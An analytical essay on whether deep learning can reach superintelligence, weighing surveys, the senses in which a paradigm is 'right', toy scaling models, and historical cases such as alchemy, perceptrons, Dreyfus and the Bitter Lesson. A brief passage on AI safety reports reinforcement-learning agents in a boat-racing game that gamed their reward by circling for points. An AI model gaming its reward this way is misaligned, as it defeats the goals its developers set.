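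Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, goes further and argues that scaling will not produce AGI and that the field needs new architectures. Alexander describes him as expecting a combination of deep learning and something else. On that view, deep learning is still a component but is insufficient under every reading. If Marcus is right, the weaker claim in *For the Record* is probably true and the stronger one is false.

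In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes OpenAI's chief executive as betting that there is another architecture to find that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. Marcus treats this as a retreat, which it is if the claim at issue is that scaling transformers will be enough. But LSTMs, which process text one token at a time, are also neural networks that learn by gradient descent, so another change of that size would not replace deep learning.

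Marcus also lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among those who have stopped believing in scaling alone. But The Decoder reports that Hassabis said in 2026 that AGI was possible within five years, so he presumably doesn't expect any missing ideas to take long. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, says they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. It isn't obvious that either ability requires anything other than a deep network.

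Some people give probabilities for a narrow reading of deep learning that covers only LLMs. One participant in a forum debate put the chance that LLMs would basically scale to AGI at about 65%, if AGI arrives before 2035. They counted reinforcement learning on long practical tasks as part of the LLM approach and treated the full automation of AI research as the real test. For superintelligence, they estimated only about 30% and said they felt even more confused about it. The remaining 35% and 70% include every future in which some other kind of deep network succeeds, so they are not the odds against deep learning.

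AAAI's survey is easy to misread for the same reason. AAAI asked respondents whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and 76% called this unlikely or very unlikely. The Decoder reported the result under the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, but the question covered all current approaches. It was also only about scaling them up, not improving them. Someone who expected a continual-learning transformer to become superintelligent could consistently have answered "very unlikely". So could Genewein and colleagues, who see no fundamental theoretical obstacle to reaching superintelligence with an extended version of the current paradigm.

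Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. They could choose which topics to answer, and AAAI says slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI. The 76% is therefore best read as a share of those who answered the question about AGI. AAAI published the results in March 2025, so the respondents had not seen 2026 models.

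Another question in the same survey comes closer to testing deep learning. AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques a system would need for human-level reasoning. Of the roughly 260 people who took the questions on reasoning, 61.8% said at least half, and 24.8% said three quarters or more. However they interpreted the question, the majority rejected purely neural systems for human-level reasoning, though the question didn't cover superintelligence. It is hard to know what respondents meant by half, since a proof checker might do a tiny fraction of a system's computation and still determine which answers users see.

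## What would make a paradigm right

Suppose deep learning gets most of the way to superintelligence and then stalls, and a language model invents a different method that gets the rest of the way. Some people would say deep learning had failed, and others would say it had worked. They could agree about what happened, and about which systems count as deep learning, and still disagree about what makes a paradigm right.

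### Four senses of "right"

A paradigm is *sufficient in principle* if some system within it would be superintelligent given unlimited resources. This is a very weak claim. For example, writing random computer programs and testing each one would eventually produce a superintelligent program, if one exists and the test can recognise it. But there are about $10^{301}$ programs that are 1,000 bits long, roughly the length of a short sentence, and no computer will ever test them all.

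Genewein and colleagues discuss a more serious example, AIXI. It is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but programs can approximate it. These programs provably improve with more computation, though the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for each equal step in intelligence.

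Building a superintelligence within a paradigm would prove that the paradigm is sufficient in principle, and so would a mathematical argument that a superintelligence must exist within it. Disproving sufficiency is harder, because a larger system might have succeeded where earlier attempts failed. A critic has to show that superintelligence requires something that no system in the paradigm could do, however large. Neither side has proved its case for deep learning yet. Genewein and colleagues lean towards thinking that deep learning is sufficient, but call the arguments for this neither complete nor conclusive.

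A paradigm is *sufficient within realistic resources* if it can reach superintelligence with the compute, data, money, labour and time that people could plausibly assemble. Until someone succeeds, the best evidence is a trend relating resources to ability, plus an estimate of how much further resources can grow. A long period of rising spending without rising ability would count against the claim. Neither kind of evidence is final, since a better algorithm can change the trend. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the central question about scaling is whether it can continue long enough to run the millions of fast human-level systems they describe.

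A paradigm is the *best available route* if it reaches superintelligence sooner or more cheaply than its rivals. These can conflict, because a company may be able to save five years by spending ten times as much. Even the cheapest route may be unaffordable. A rival that got there first, or for less money, would show that a paradigm was not the best route. Showing beforehand that a paradigm is the best is much harder, because most rivals are young and some don't exist yet. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, describing current general-purpose world models as "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", a reference to a 2019 language model. If he is right, comparing a world model with a 2026 LLM mostly measures how much money people have spent on each.

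Finally, a paradigm *leads to the successor* if it helps produce the paradigm that reaches superintelligence, without getting there itself. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now heads Convergent Research, told the publication Transformer that a scaled-up LLM might invent a way to learn continually even if it can't do so itself, "because it's a researcher". He doubts that this will happen soon.

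A forum post about AI safety research, *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, similarly contrasts approaches that make progress on the problem in front of them with approaches that open up better lines of research. The post paraphrases a researcher, with little confidence in the details, as saying that his own approach was not the right paradigm, which was perhaps three paradigms away, but that it was likely to produce something closer to the right one. A reader added that some research is valuable because it shows where the researchers are wrong. Deep learning could help in this way too, if people could learn from its failures exactly what to look for next.

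"Helps to produce" needs a limit. Video games paid for much of the development of the graphics chips that made deep learning practical, but that doesn't make video games the right paradigm for recognising images. A reasonable test is whether the successor would have arrived much later without work done by deep learning systems. Deep learning would pass if an LLM proposed the new learning algorithm or ran most of the experiments behind it, but not if it only contributed profits from selling chatbots. The claim would be false if people designed the successor with little help from deep learning systems.

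### A simple formal statement

Let $A_P(R)$ be the ability of the best system that paradigm $P$ can yield with resources $R$. Let $T$ be the ability at which a system counts as superintelligent, and $R_{\max}$ the most that people could realistically assemble. The paradigm is adequate if

$$A_P(R_{\max}) \ge T$$

It helps to define $C_P$ as the smallest amount of resources with which $P$ reaches $T$, and to call it infinite if no amount is enough. A paradigm is sufficient in principle if $C_P$ is finite, and sufficient within realistic resources if $C_P \le R_{\max}$. It is the cheapest route if $C_P$ is also lower than the cost of every rival. To lead to a successor $Q$, the paradigm has to leave enough resources to build it:

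$$R_1 + C'_Q \le R_{\max}$$

Here $R_1$ is what people spend on $P$ before its systems can do the necessary research, and $C'_Q$ is what the successor costs once they have done it. (Chips and data that serve both paradigms count only once.)

The formula treats resources as one number, although money can't always buy time or data. It also treats ability as one number, as does the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure that Genewein and colleagues draw on. That score averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight. Real systems are uneven, so an average can hide failures. A system that scored 120 on nine tasks and 0 on the tenth would average 108 and pass a threshold of 100. DeepMind's bar requires success on virtually all tasks, so $A_P$ should mostly reflect how well a system does on its worst tasks.

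### Ceilings, costs and missing concepts

A paradigm can be inadequate because it has a *ceiling*, an ability below $T$ that its systems never exceed. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that LLMs have a "natural ceiling" at existing human knowledge because they get almost all their power from imitating human text. One reader replied that reinforcement learning can reward a model for solving problems that no human has solved, as long as a proof checker or an experiment can score the answer. If so, the ceiling applies to imitation and not to deep learning as a whole. A convincing case for a ceiling has to explain why systems can't exceed it, as Byrnes tries to do, because a plateau in performance may be temporary.

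*Requirements that grow too fast* are a different problem. The paradigm would reach $T$ eventually, but $C_P$ is larger than $R_{\max}$. Consider a salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities, and a computer that finds it by measuring every possible route. With 10,000 times as much computation, the same method can handle only 23 cities, because the three extra cities multiply the number of routes by $20 \times 21 \times 22 = 9{,}240$. The salesman's problem is "NP-hard", and Genewein and colleagues say that adding compute is famously ineffective for such problems. But the impossible amount of computation comes from measuring every route, and people use shortcuts that find very good routes without doing that.

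Those shortcuts are also an example of what a paradigm might lack. A paradigm has a *missing concept* when superintelligence depends on an idea that ordinary work inside the paradigm doesn't supply. Suppose a superintelligence has to revise its own concepts as it runs experiments, but every laboratory builds networks that never change after training. Making the networks larger, cleaning the data and buying better chips won't produce the missing idea, even if it is short enough to fit on a single page. Transformer reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind puts the chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas at roughly 50%.

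A graph of ability against spending goes flat whether the systems have hit a ceiling or researchers are missing a concept. If the systems have hit a ceiling, researchers should build something else, but if a concept is missing, they might find it and carry on with much the same systems. Whether the old paradigm then counts as a success depends on how broadly we define it. For example, a way for deep networks to keep learning after training would vindicate deep learning but refute the claim that frozen LLMs are enough.

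Real paradigms can have more than one of these problems. A missing concept may also make the resources needed grow quickly, as it does for the salesman who doesn't know the shortcuts.

### Three invented paradigms

An example with made-up numbers shows why it matters which problem a paradigm has. Suppose superintelligence starts at 100 points and people can assemble 10,000 times the compute they use today, which is four tenfold increases.

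Paradigm A scores 75 today but levels off at 80. Paradigm B scores 50 and gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute. Paradigm C scores only 25 but gains 25 points each time. For B and C, a paradigm that starts at $s$ and gains $g$ points per tenfold increase has this score after compute has grown $k$ times:

$$A(k) = s + g\log_{10}k$$

Setting the score to 100 gives the growth in compute that the paradigm needs:

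$$k = 10^{(100-s)/g}$$

B is 50 points short and needs five tenfold increases, or 100,000 times more compute. C is 75 points short but needs only three, or 1,000 times more.

| Paradigm | Score today | Compute needed to reach 100 | Score with 10,000 times more compute | Score if methods also become ten times more efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | No amount is enough | At most 80 | At most 80 |
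| B | 50 | 100,000 times more | 90 | 100 |
| C | 25 | 1,000 times more | 125 | 150 |

With a tenfold gain in efficiency, the 10,000-fold increase in compute has the effect of a 100,000-fold increase, which is exactly what B needs. A would reach 80 sooner but still not pass it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that training algorithms have become about three times more efficient each year, so a tenfold gain is a fairly ordinary amount of progress. Needing ten times too much compute is therefore a much smaller problem for a paradigm than having a ceiling.

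Today's ranking is the reverse of the final one. A laboratory that chose by current scores would pick A, and C wouldn't overtake B until compute had grown about 46 times. But the calculation depends heavily on the gain per tenfold increase in compute, which researchers have to estimate from past results. If B actually gains 9 points, it needs about 360,000 times more compute to reach the target. If it gains 12.5, it needs exactly 10,000 times more and reaches the target without any help. The calculation also assumes straight lines, and Genewein and colleagues note that simple scaling laws sometimes break down.

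A might still be useful despite its ceiling, because a system that scores 80 might be good enough at research to discover C. A laboratory could also keep A until it levels off and then switch. Scott Alexander expects something like this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He argues that new paradigms have mattered in the past because they let scaling continue once the old one stopped turning scale into results efficiently. He thinks laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while LLMs still improve with scale. If progress stopped, he expects them to spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already had, and then to use their existing compute on whichever one worked.

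In the example, C would go almost straight to 125 after such a switch. This assumes that somebody has already thought of C and that engineers can quickly learn to run it at full size. Alexander defends the second assumption by arguing that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which companies have now done. But they also spent those years learning to train transformers, and some of what they learned may not apply to C.

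### The weak and strong theses

*For the Record* predicts that deep learning will not be sufficient for superintelligence (its "weak thesis") and that the first superintelligence will contain no deep learning (its "strong thesis").

A superintelligent deep learning system would refute the weak thesis. No failure to build one could fully confirm it, because the post sets no deadline and no limit on resources. If "sufficient" means sufficient in principle, the weak thesis is false of paradigm B, which would produce superintelligence with enough compute. If it means sufficient within realistic resources, the thesis is true of B until somebody finds the tenfold gain in efficiency. One commenter contradicted the thesis by asserting that scaling DreamerV3, a deep learning system that practises inside its own learned world model, would produce a superintelligence. The commenter didn't estimate the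 resources this would take, so the claim could also be true in principle and useless in practice.

The strong thesis is easier to refute, because finding any deep network inside the first superintelligence would refute it. But nobody can check until a superintelligence exists.

Despite their names, the strong thesis doesn't imply the weak one. If deep learning could reach superintelligence in 2045, but a rival approach without neural networks gets there in 2040, the strong thesis is true and the weak one false. The weak thesis could also be true and the strong one false, if the first superintelligence combines deep networks with a symbolic reasoner and no deep network could have reached superintelligence alone.

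The strong thesis seems much less likely, because it has to hold for every part of the system. Suppose a superintelligence has ten parts, and each has an 80% chance of containing no deep learning. If these chances were independent, the whole system would have about an 11% chance of containing none. They probably aren't independent, since a designer with a far better way of learning might use it everywhere. But deep networks already handle images and speech well, so a designer would need a reason to replace them there. One commenter put the strong thesis below 15% and said 95% confidence in it would seem "really wild".

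Both theses could be true even if deep learning led to the successor. A deep learning system could invent the entire successor without refuting the strong thesis, as long as the successor contained no deep learning, just as help with designing the chips doesn't refute it. Another commenter thought the key question was whether an AI built with machine learning could build a superintelligence to succeed it, which neither thesis answers.

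### The first superintelligence and later ones

The strong thesis sensibly covers only the *first* superintelligence. In a forum debate about whether alignment research would survive a change of paradigm, one participant said that even wildly superhuman AI might not need new paradigms, though they would probably arrive by then because AIs would be doing so much research. Another found it hard to imagine wildly superhuman AI without new paradigms, and asked whether "jupiter brains", hypothetical computers with about the mass of a planet, would run neural networks and reason in human language.

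The first participant agreed that a literal Jupiter brain would very probably use something completely different from machine learning. They claimed only that people might first reach wildly superhuman AI by scaling up machine learning, mostly deep learning. They had also chosen the word "needed" deliberately, because developers could stay with deep learning to keep using the safety tools designed for it, even if another method would be more competitive.

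The sceptic accepted that somebody could try this by turning down every opportunity to switch, but thought it very unlikely that anyone would. They were also unsure whether it would work, because scaling might hit a ceiling first, or its need for resources might grow faster than the AIs' ability to produce them.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the first superintelligence from much later ones. The Wright brothers were right to use a piston engine, even though modern airliners use jets. Deep learning could likewise be enough to build the first superintelligence and become obsolete soon afterwards. The participants still disagreed about whether developers would stay with deep learning once something better was available, which depends on what the best available route is and what developers care about.

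### Whether a paradigm is wise to pursue

A paradigm could be sufficient, fast and cheap without being *wise to pursue*, which also depends on what its systems would do and who would control them. Marblestone told *Transformer* that the current paradigm isn't based much on neuroscience, but that one based closely on it "might be pretty dangerous".

Marblestone thinks we may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising LLMs first. He argues that LLMs learn from an enormous sample of human writing and so absorb something close to ordinary human values, which developers can then adjust. A system that learned only from its own experience would have no such starting point. For example, OpenAI's reinforcement learning agents in a boat-racing game learned to collect points by driving in circles instead of finishing the race. The argument is weaker for recent models than for early chatbots, because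 reinforcement learning now makes up a larger share of training, and it rewards results whether or not a person would have approved of the method.

A brain-based system might be stronger because people learn a lot from little data. In an interview with Marblestone, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that LLMs get far more data than a human does and still have a small fraction of a human's capabilities. Marblestone suggests that the difference comes more from the brain's reward functions, the built-in signals that steer what it learns, than from its architecture. But he told Transformer that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world, rather than better learners in general. An instinct for faces, for example, may not help with predicting how a protein folds.

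Efficiency can be dangerous. Paradigm C needs only a tenth of the compute that people could assemble, so an organisation with a tenth of the largest possible budget could build a superintelligence with it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that a brain-like paradigm will need "frighteningly little training compute" and will take between zero and 30 person-years of research to go from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence. Governments could hardly control such a technology by watching data centres. Byrnes also complains that campaigns against LLMs help the researchers who want to replace LLMs with something more powerful, and he considers those researchers' work the most dangerous of all.

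Byrnes calls his estimate of the research effort unusual, and several readers thought he had too little evidence for it. One pointed out that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, and saw no reason to expect it to do so within ten years. Another answered that experiments have only recently become cheap. This reader roughly estimated that a training run using as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime costs about $200,000, and will cost about $30,000 in five years. On those grounds alone, the reader still wouldn't put the probability of AGI within ten years above about 25%.

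Brain-like AI could also be safer than LLMs. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli et al., 2024), which Marblestone co-wrote, calls humans "an attractive model for AI safety". This is compatible with his warning, since studying the brain to make AI safer differs from copying its learning ability to make AI stronger. A reader of Byrnes's essay argued that new paradigms could vary widely in safety, and that a truly brain-like AI might be altruistic for the same reasons that some people are. But developers would have to copy whatever makes those people kind, and might manage to copy only the fast learning.

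## Earlier approaches that effort could not rescue

People who doubt deep learning often compare it with older approaches that never reached their main goal despite a great deal of work. Alchemy is the usual comparison, though early neural networks and hand-written rules also come up. Some of the reasons people gave for abandoning these approaches were much better than others, and one bad reason put many researchers off the work that later became deep learning.

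### Why no furnace could make gold

A lead atom has 82 protons in its nucleus and a gold atom has 79, so turning lead into gold requires removing three protons from each nucleus. Heating, dissolving and distilling only rearrange the electrons around the nucleus, which involves a few electronvolts of energy per atom. Removing just one proton from a lead nucleus takes about eight million electronvolts.

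A hot furnace, at 1,500 kelvin, gives each atom a typical thermal energy $kT$ of about 0.13 electronvolts. The chance that an atom has a much larger energy $E$ at any moment is roughly

$$e^{-E/kT} = e^{-8{,}000{,}000/0.13} \approx 10^{-27{,}000{,}000}$$

More lead, more furnaces and more centuries would not have helped the alchemists, because the visible universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. A furnace would have to be thousands of times hotter than the centre of the sun for its typical thermal energy to reach eight million electronvolts.

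This argument rules out every chemical recipe, including those that nobody tried. But no one could have made it in 1500, when nobody knew that atoms had nuclei. A sceptic at the time would have been right without a very good reason, because the only evidence was a long record of failure, which was equally consistent with the right recipe being about to be found.

Physicists did eventually turn lead into gold. CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC* describes 2025 measurements of what happens when two lead nuclei narrowly miss each other at almost the speed of light. Each nucleus carries a strong electric charge, so the near miss produces an intense pulse of light that can knock protons out of a nucleus. The four main experiments at the Large Hadron Collider made about 86 billion gold nuclei this way between 2015 and 2018. The gold weighed 29 picograms in total,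 trillions of times too little for a piece of jewellery, and each nucleus broke up almost immediately.

The alchemists' goal was therefore possible, but their methods could never have reached it. The successful method relied on the concept of a nucleus, which no amount of work on furnaces would have supplied. (It is also hopeless as a business, so it is sufficient in principle but not within realistic resources.)

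### Single-layer perceptrons

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the weights after mistakes. According to Transformer, the New York Times called the perceptron the embryo of a computer that would one day walk, talk and be conscious.

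A perceptron of this kind can't compute exclusive-or, which is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the inputs have weights $a$ and $b$, and the threshold is $\theta$. The four possible inputs (neither on, only the first, only the second, both) require

$$0 \le \theta, \qquad a > \theta, \qquad b > \theta, \qquad a + b \le \theta$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $a + b > 2\theta$. Since $\theta$ isn't negative, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, so $a + b > \theta$, which contradicts the last condition. No suitable weights exist, so no amount of training can find them.

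In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) proved results of the same form about tasks that people wanted machines to do. The book's perceptrons can weigh the outputs of fixed detectors, each of which looks at part of a picture, instead of raw inputs. One theorem is about whether a perceptron whose detectors each see only a small patch can tell if a figure is all in one piece.

A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that redrawing either end joins the pieces, but redrawing both ends leaves two pieces again. Because no detector covers both ends, the effects of the two changes on the perceptron's total add up. Either change alone must raise the total above the threshold for the perceptron to classify the figure correctly as connected. Making both changes raises the total even further, so the perceptron wrongly classifies that figure as connected too.

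Another result concerns parity, the task of telling whether the number of inputs that are on is odd or even. Liu's notes on the book give a theorem for tasks like this, where shuffling the inputs doesn't change the answer. If a perceptron can do such a task, it can do it with equal weights on all detectors that shuffling would turn into one another. With those weights, the perceptron's total depends only on $m$, the number of inputs that are on. If no detector looks at more than $k$ inputs, the total is a polynomial in $m$ of degree at most $k$. For $n$ inputs, the total has to cross the threshold $n$ times as $m$ goes from 0 to $n$, but a polynomial of degree $k$ can cross it at most $k$ times. So $k$ must be at least $n$, which means that some detector has to look at every input.

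These theorems are correct, but they depend on restricting the detectors. A perceptron with one extra detector that fires when both inputs are on can compute exclusive-or by checking whether $x + y - 2xy$ exceeds one half. Minsky and Papert acknowledged this, explaining that without restrictions there would be no theory, because one of the detectors could compute the answer by itself.

A multi-layer network escapes the restriction because its earlier layers can learn whatever detectors the later layers need. But in 1969 nobody knew an efficient way to train the earlier layers, according to *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter from a university course. Minsky and Papert guessed that adding layers would be fruitless, though they presented this as an intuition for others to test. Many readers took their book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end.

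In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) conceded that the book had shown much less than this, and that it was misleading to suggest that single-layer networks were the heart of the field. He also pointed out that more than half of the book was about what perceptrons could do. By then a multi-layer network had learned exclusive-or, a task with only four possible inputs, but it took 2,232 rounds of training. Papert found this slowness more interesting than the success, and wanted a theory that would explain which tasks such networks learn quickly.

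It isn't clear how much the misreading delayed neural networks. In a discussion of the history *The Perceptron Controversy*, a computer engineer argued that special hardware for neural networks would have been unavoidably expensive, because a neural network uses all its weights for every answer, while an ordinary program reuses a small amount of circuitry. Another participant replied that TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s, took only about $2 \times 10^{13}$ operations to train. They thought 1960s hardware could have updated 10,000 weights 10,000 times a second, enough to train it in two or three days. The engineer answered that programs like TD-Gammon weren't useful applications. If the engineer is right, neural networks would have struggled in the 1970s even if nobody had written a book against them.

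### Tree-climbing and the moon

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) argued that symbolic AI kept having early successes followed by unexpected difficulties. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 a chess program he had written with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years, and the main result was a better understanding of how hard translation was.

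The philosopher Dreyfus objected partly to how researchers measured success. One popular book defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. He wrote that by that definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards a flight to the moon. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had noticed the same mistake in machine translation and called it the "first-step fallacy". The early systems had solved many problems, but only the simplest, and people assumed that the few remaining would be no harder.

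The fallacy is real, but we can spot it without knowing whether the later steps are possible. We know the man in the tree will fail because we know how tall trees grow. Dreyfus himself mentioned that AI might instead be like accelerating towards the speed of light, where progress continues but gets harder and harder. We can't tell from a few disappointing years which comparison fits.

Dreyfus did try to show where progress would stop. He argued that people rely on abilities that a program can't have, such as tolerating ambiguity. For example, a chess program needs a definition of "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and whether a forced checkmate is coming. But defining those conditions precisely means asking which pieces are in danger, so the definition eventually becomes circular. Human players avoid this by making their idea of danger only as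 precise as the position requires. Dreyfus concluded that no digital computer could translate natural language or recognise varied or distorted patterns, and that progress would need a completely different kind of machine, whose only existing prototype was the brain.

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) replied that Dreyfus kept treating the failure of one program as proof that no program could succeed. He also complained that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers, since a machine with a million times the capacity of those of the 1950s might do tasks they couldn't. Papert added that a computer had beaten Dreyfus at chess while his paper was in press.

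Papert was right about the logic, because Dreyfus's argument was about rules that a programmer can state explicitly, but his conclusion was about the machine that runs them. Ordinary digital chips now run deep networks that translate languages and recognise faces in poor light. Dreyfus himself quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, imagining a computer whose single parts would not have "simple, easily described functions". This describes a neural network well, and a digital computer can simulate one with plain arithmetic.

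Still, Dreyfus was largely right about the symbolic methods of his day. Hand-written rules never produced good general translation, which eventually came from systems that learned from examples.

### Knowledge written by hand

Supporters of symbolic AI argued, reasonably, that their early programs had failed because they didn't know enough. Transformer describes how researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. These programs became known as expert systems, and in the 1980s many companies built them for narrow jobs. The systems left out whatever the experts knew but couldn't put into words, which Polanyi called tacit knowledge.

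Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, was the most ambitious attempt to write down common sense, such as the fact that a person can't be in two places at once. The plan was for staff to enter facts by hand until the system knew enough to learn the rest by reading. They entered millions of statements over the following decades, but the system never took over the work of adding knowledge.

Hand-coded rules can express anything a computer can do, including the arithmetic of a neural network with every weight written out. The labor of writing them is therefore a more plausible reason the approach failed than any limit on what they can express. Suppose the right interpretation of a sentence depends on 20 yes-or-no facts about its context. There are about a million combinations of those facts, and writing a rule for each would take one person almost 90 working years at ten minutes per rule.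 With 30 facts, it would take about 90,000 years. A clever programmer can cover many combinations with one rule, but then has to find all the exceptions.

The cost was so high because symbolic AI lacked a good general way for machines to get knowledge from data. In 1960 two researchers, Selfridge and Neisser, complained that no pattern-recognition program could invent the features it used, so each one was limited by its programmers' ingenuity. Dreyfus quotes them and notes that a later program had already partly solved the problem. Once deep networks provided a good general way to learn from data, paying people to write down common sense looked like a poor use of money.

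This is a good reason to give up on writing all of a machine's knowledge by hand, but not to abandon symbols, which several current systems combine with neural networks.

### Whether general methods always win

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, draws on 70 years of AI research to argue that methods that use more and more computation eventually beat those that rely on human knowledge of the problem, and by a large margin. Researchers build in what they know because it helps straight away and is satisfying. Later, progress levels off, and someone using a simpler method with far more computation overtakes them.

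A typical research project is too short for the price of computation to fall much, so adding human knowledge looks like the only way to improve a system. But if the price halves every two years, the same money buys about a thousand times as much computation after twenty years. Sutton thinks only search, which tries out possibilities, and learning can make use of such increases without limit.

The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later, with a program that combined search with learning from games against itself. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built around knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later continued the trend. In computer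 vision, deep networks have replaced most of the detectors for edges and simple shapes that researchers once designed.

Brooks (2019) responded within a week in *A Better Lesson*. Vision is probably the easiest of the four cases to dispute, because Sutton acknowledges that the winning networks had convolution built in. Convolution means applying the same small detector at every position in an image. Connecting every pixel of a 200-by-200 image to a layer of the same size takes 1.6 billion weights, while a 5-by-5 convolution needs 25. The saving comes from the human knowledge that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. Sutton's defenders can reply that transformers later dropped most of this structure and did at least as well when they had enough images to learn from. Both points seem right, because built-in knowledge can help a great deal for a decade or two and very little afterwards.

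An older case fits the rule less well. Dreyfus describes two programs that proved theorems in elementary logic. One imitated human rules of thumb and proved 38 of 52 theorems. The other, by Hao Wang, proved all 52 in under five minutes. Its advantage came from a better understanding of the problem rather than from computing power, since it used an algorithm suited to that part of logic and needed no search.

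Sutton also chose his cases after the results were in. The perceptron was a general learning method too, but Minsky and Papert report that making perceptrons bigger and running them longer usually didn't help much. Someone who had read *The Bitter Lesson* in 1965 might have spent heavily on very large single-layer networks. Sutton's rule is to favour methods that keep improving with more computation, but we may only find out which ones do by trying them.

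Some systematic evidence supports Sutton's view. The encyclopaedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study that found "a strong adherence" to his principles in twenty years of papers from a leading computer-vision conference. This shows that the field moved in the direction he describes, but not how well the abandoned methods would have done with the same money.

DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that general methods with more computation keep winning, but asks which problems this covers and suggests that the bitter lesson may be different for others. Success was fairly easy to measure in Sutton's cases, since a game has a winner and a transcript can be compared with what the speaker said, but new scientific ideas are much harder to score.

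Even if Sutton is entirely right, his rule favours deep learning over hand-written knowledge, but not necessarily over other learning methods. A different learning method that made better use of computation would also fit his rule.

### What a convincing verdict needs

The arguments against alchemy and single-layer perceptrons work because every system in each class shares a limitation that rules out the goal. Chemical reactions don't change atomic nuclei, so they can't turn another metal into gold. A single-layer perceptron adds up the evidence from each input separately, but exclusive-or depends on the combination of inputs. Neither argument relies on how well any particular system performed.

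A case against deep learning would have to do the same for all the systems that people might reasonably build with it. Some language models miscount objects, but the next version may not. A network can't store new knowledge in its weights if they never change, but developers could let them change. A critic should therefore say which modifications would escape the argument and explain why researchers won't make them.

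Results about a narrower class of systems are easier to prove but less useful. Minsky and Papert could prove so much about perceptrons because perceptrons are simple, and Papert recalled that some of their conjectures still took years to prove or refute. He was suspicious of anyone who felt certain about what larger systems could never do. He also doubted that any one mechanism would explain all of intelligence. Minsky likewise argued in *Logical vs. Analogical* for building systems from diverse parts instead of looking for a single "Right Way". In their view, as in Marcus's, deep learning would be one component among several.

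The lack of an impossibility proof is only weak evidence that deep learning can produce superintelligence. In the 1960s two AI researchers wrote that nobody had demonstrated an insurmountable obstacle to human-level machine intelligence. Dreyfus rewrote their passage as a speech by a fifteenth-century alchemist, who says the same about finding the philosopher's stone.

Without a proof either way, people have to judge an approach by how fast its systems are improving, which can mislead them badly. According to Dreyfus, chess programs barely improved in the nine years before 1965, but in 1997 a chess program beat the world champion.

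## Theoretical arguments that neural networks can or cannot suffice

Theoretical arguments about what neural networks can achieve range from theorems about one architecture to philosophical claims that no machine could think. An argument that applies to every computer can't help anyone choose between deep learning and another kind of AI. An argument against machine intelligence must contain a mistake if it also implies that evolved brains can't be intelligent.

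### A suitable network exists for almost any function

The best-known result in favour of neural networks is the universal approximation theorem. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a network with a single layer between its input and its output can imitate any continuous function as closely as anyone likes. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, state a general version in order to dispute what people infer from it. Take a continuous function $f$, a closed and bounded range of inputs $K$, and a permitted error $\varepsilon$. Some choice of the numbers $A$, $b$ and $C$ then gives

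$$\sup_{x \in K}\,\lVert f(x) - C\,\sigma(Ax+b)\rVert < \varepsilon$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that each unit in the middle layer applies to its input. Any continuous function will do for $\sigma$ unless it is a polynomial. (Adding up polynomials of degree three never gives anything more complicated than degree three.)

With one input, this works because straight pieces can closely follow a curve. Suppose each unit outputs zero until its input reaches some value, then rises in a straight line. Adding up such units gives a graph made of straight pieces, with a bend wherever a unit switches on. Ten pieces follow the curve $x^2$ between 0 and 1 to within 0.0025, and twenty to within about 0.0006.

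The universal approximation theorem puts no practical limit on the size of the network. Dividing the range of one input into ten intervals takes about ten units, but dividing the range of each of the 784 pixels in a small grey picture the same way makes $10^{784}$ combinations. Networks that recognise pictures use vastly fewer units because real pictures have a lot of structure, which the theorem doesn't use.

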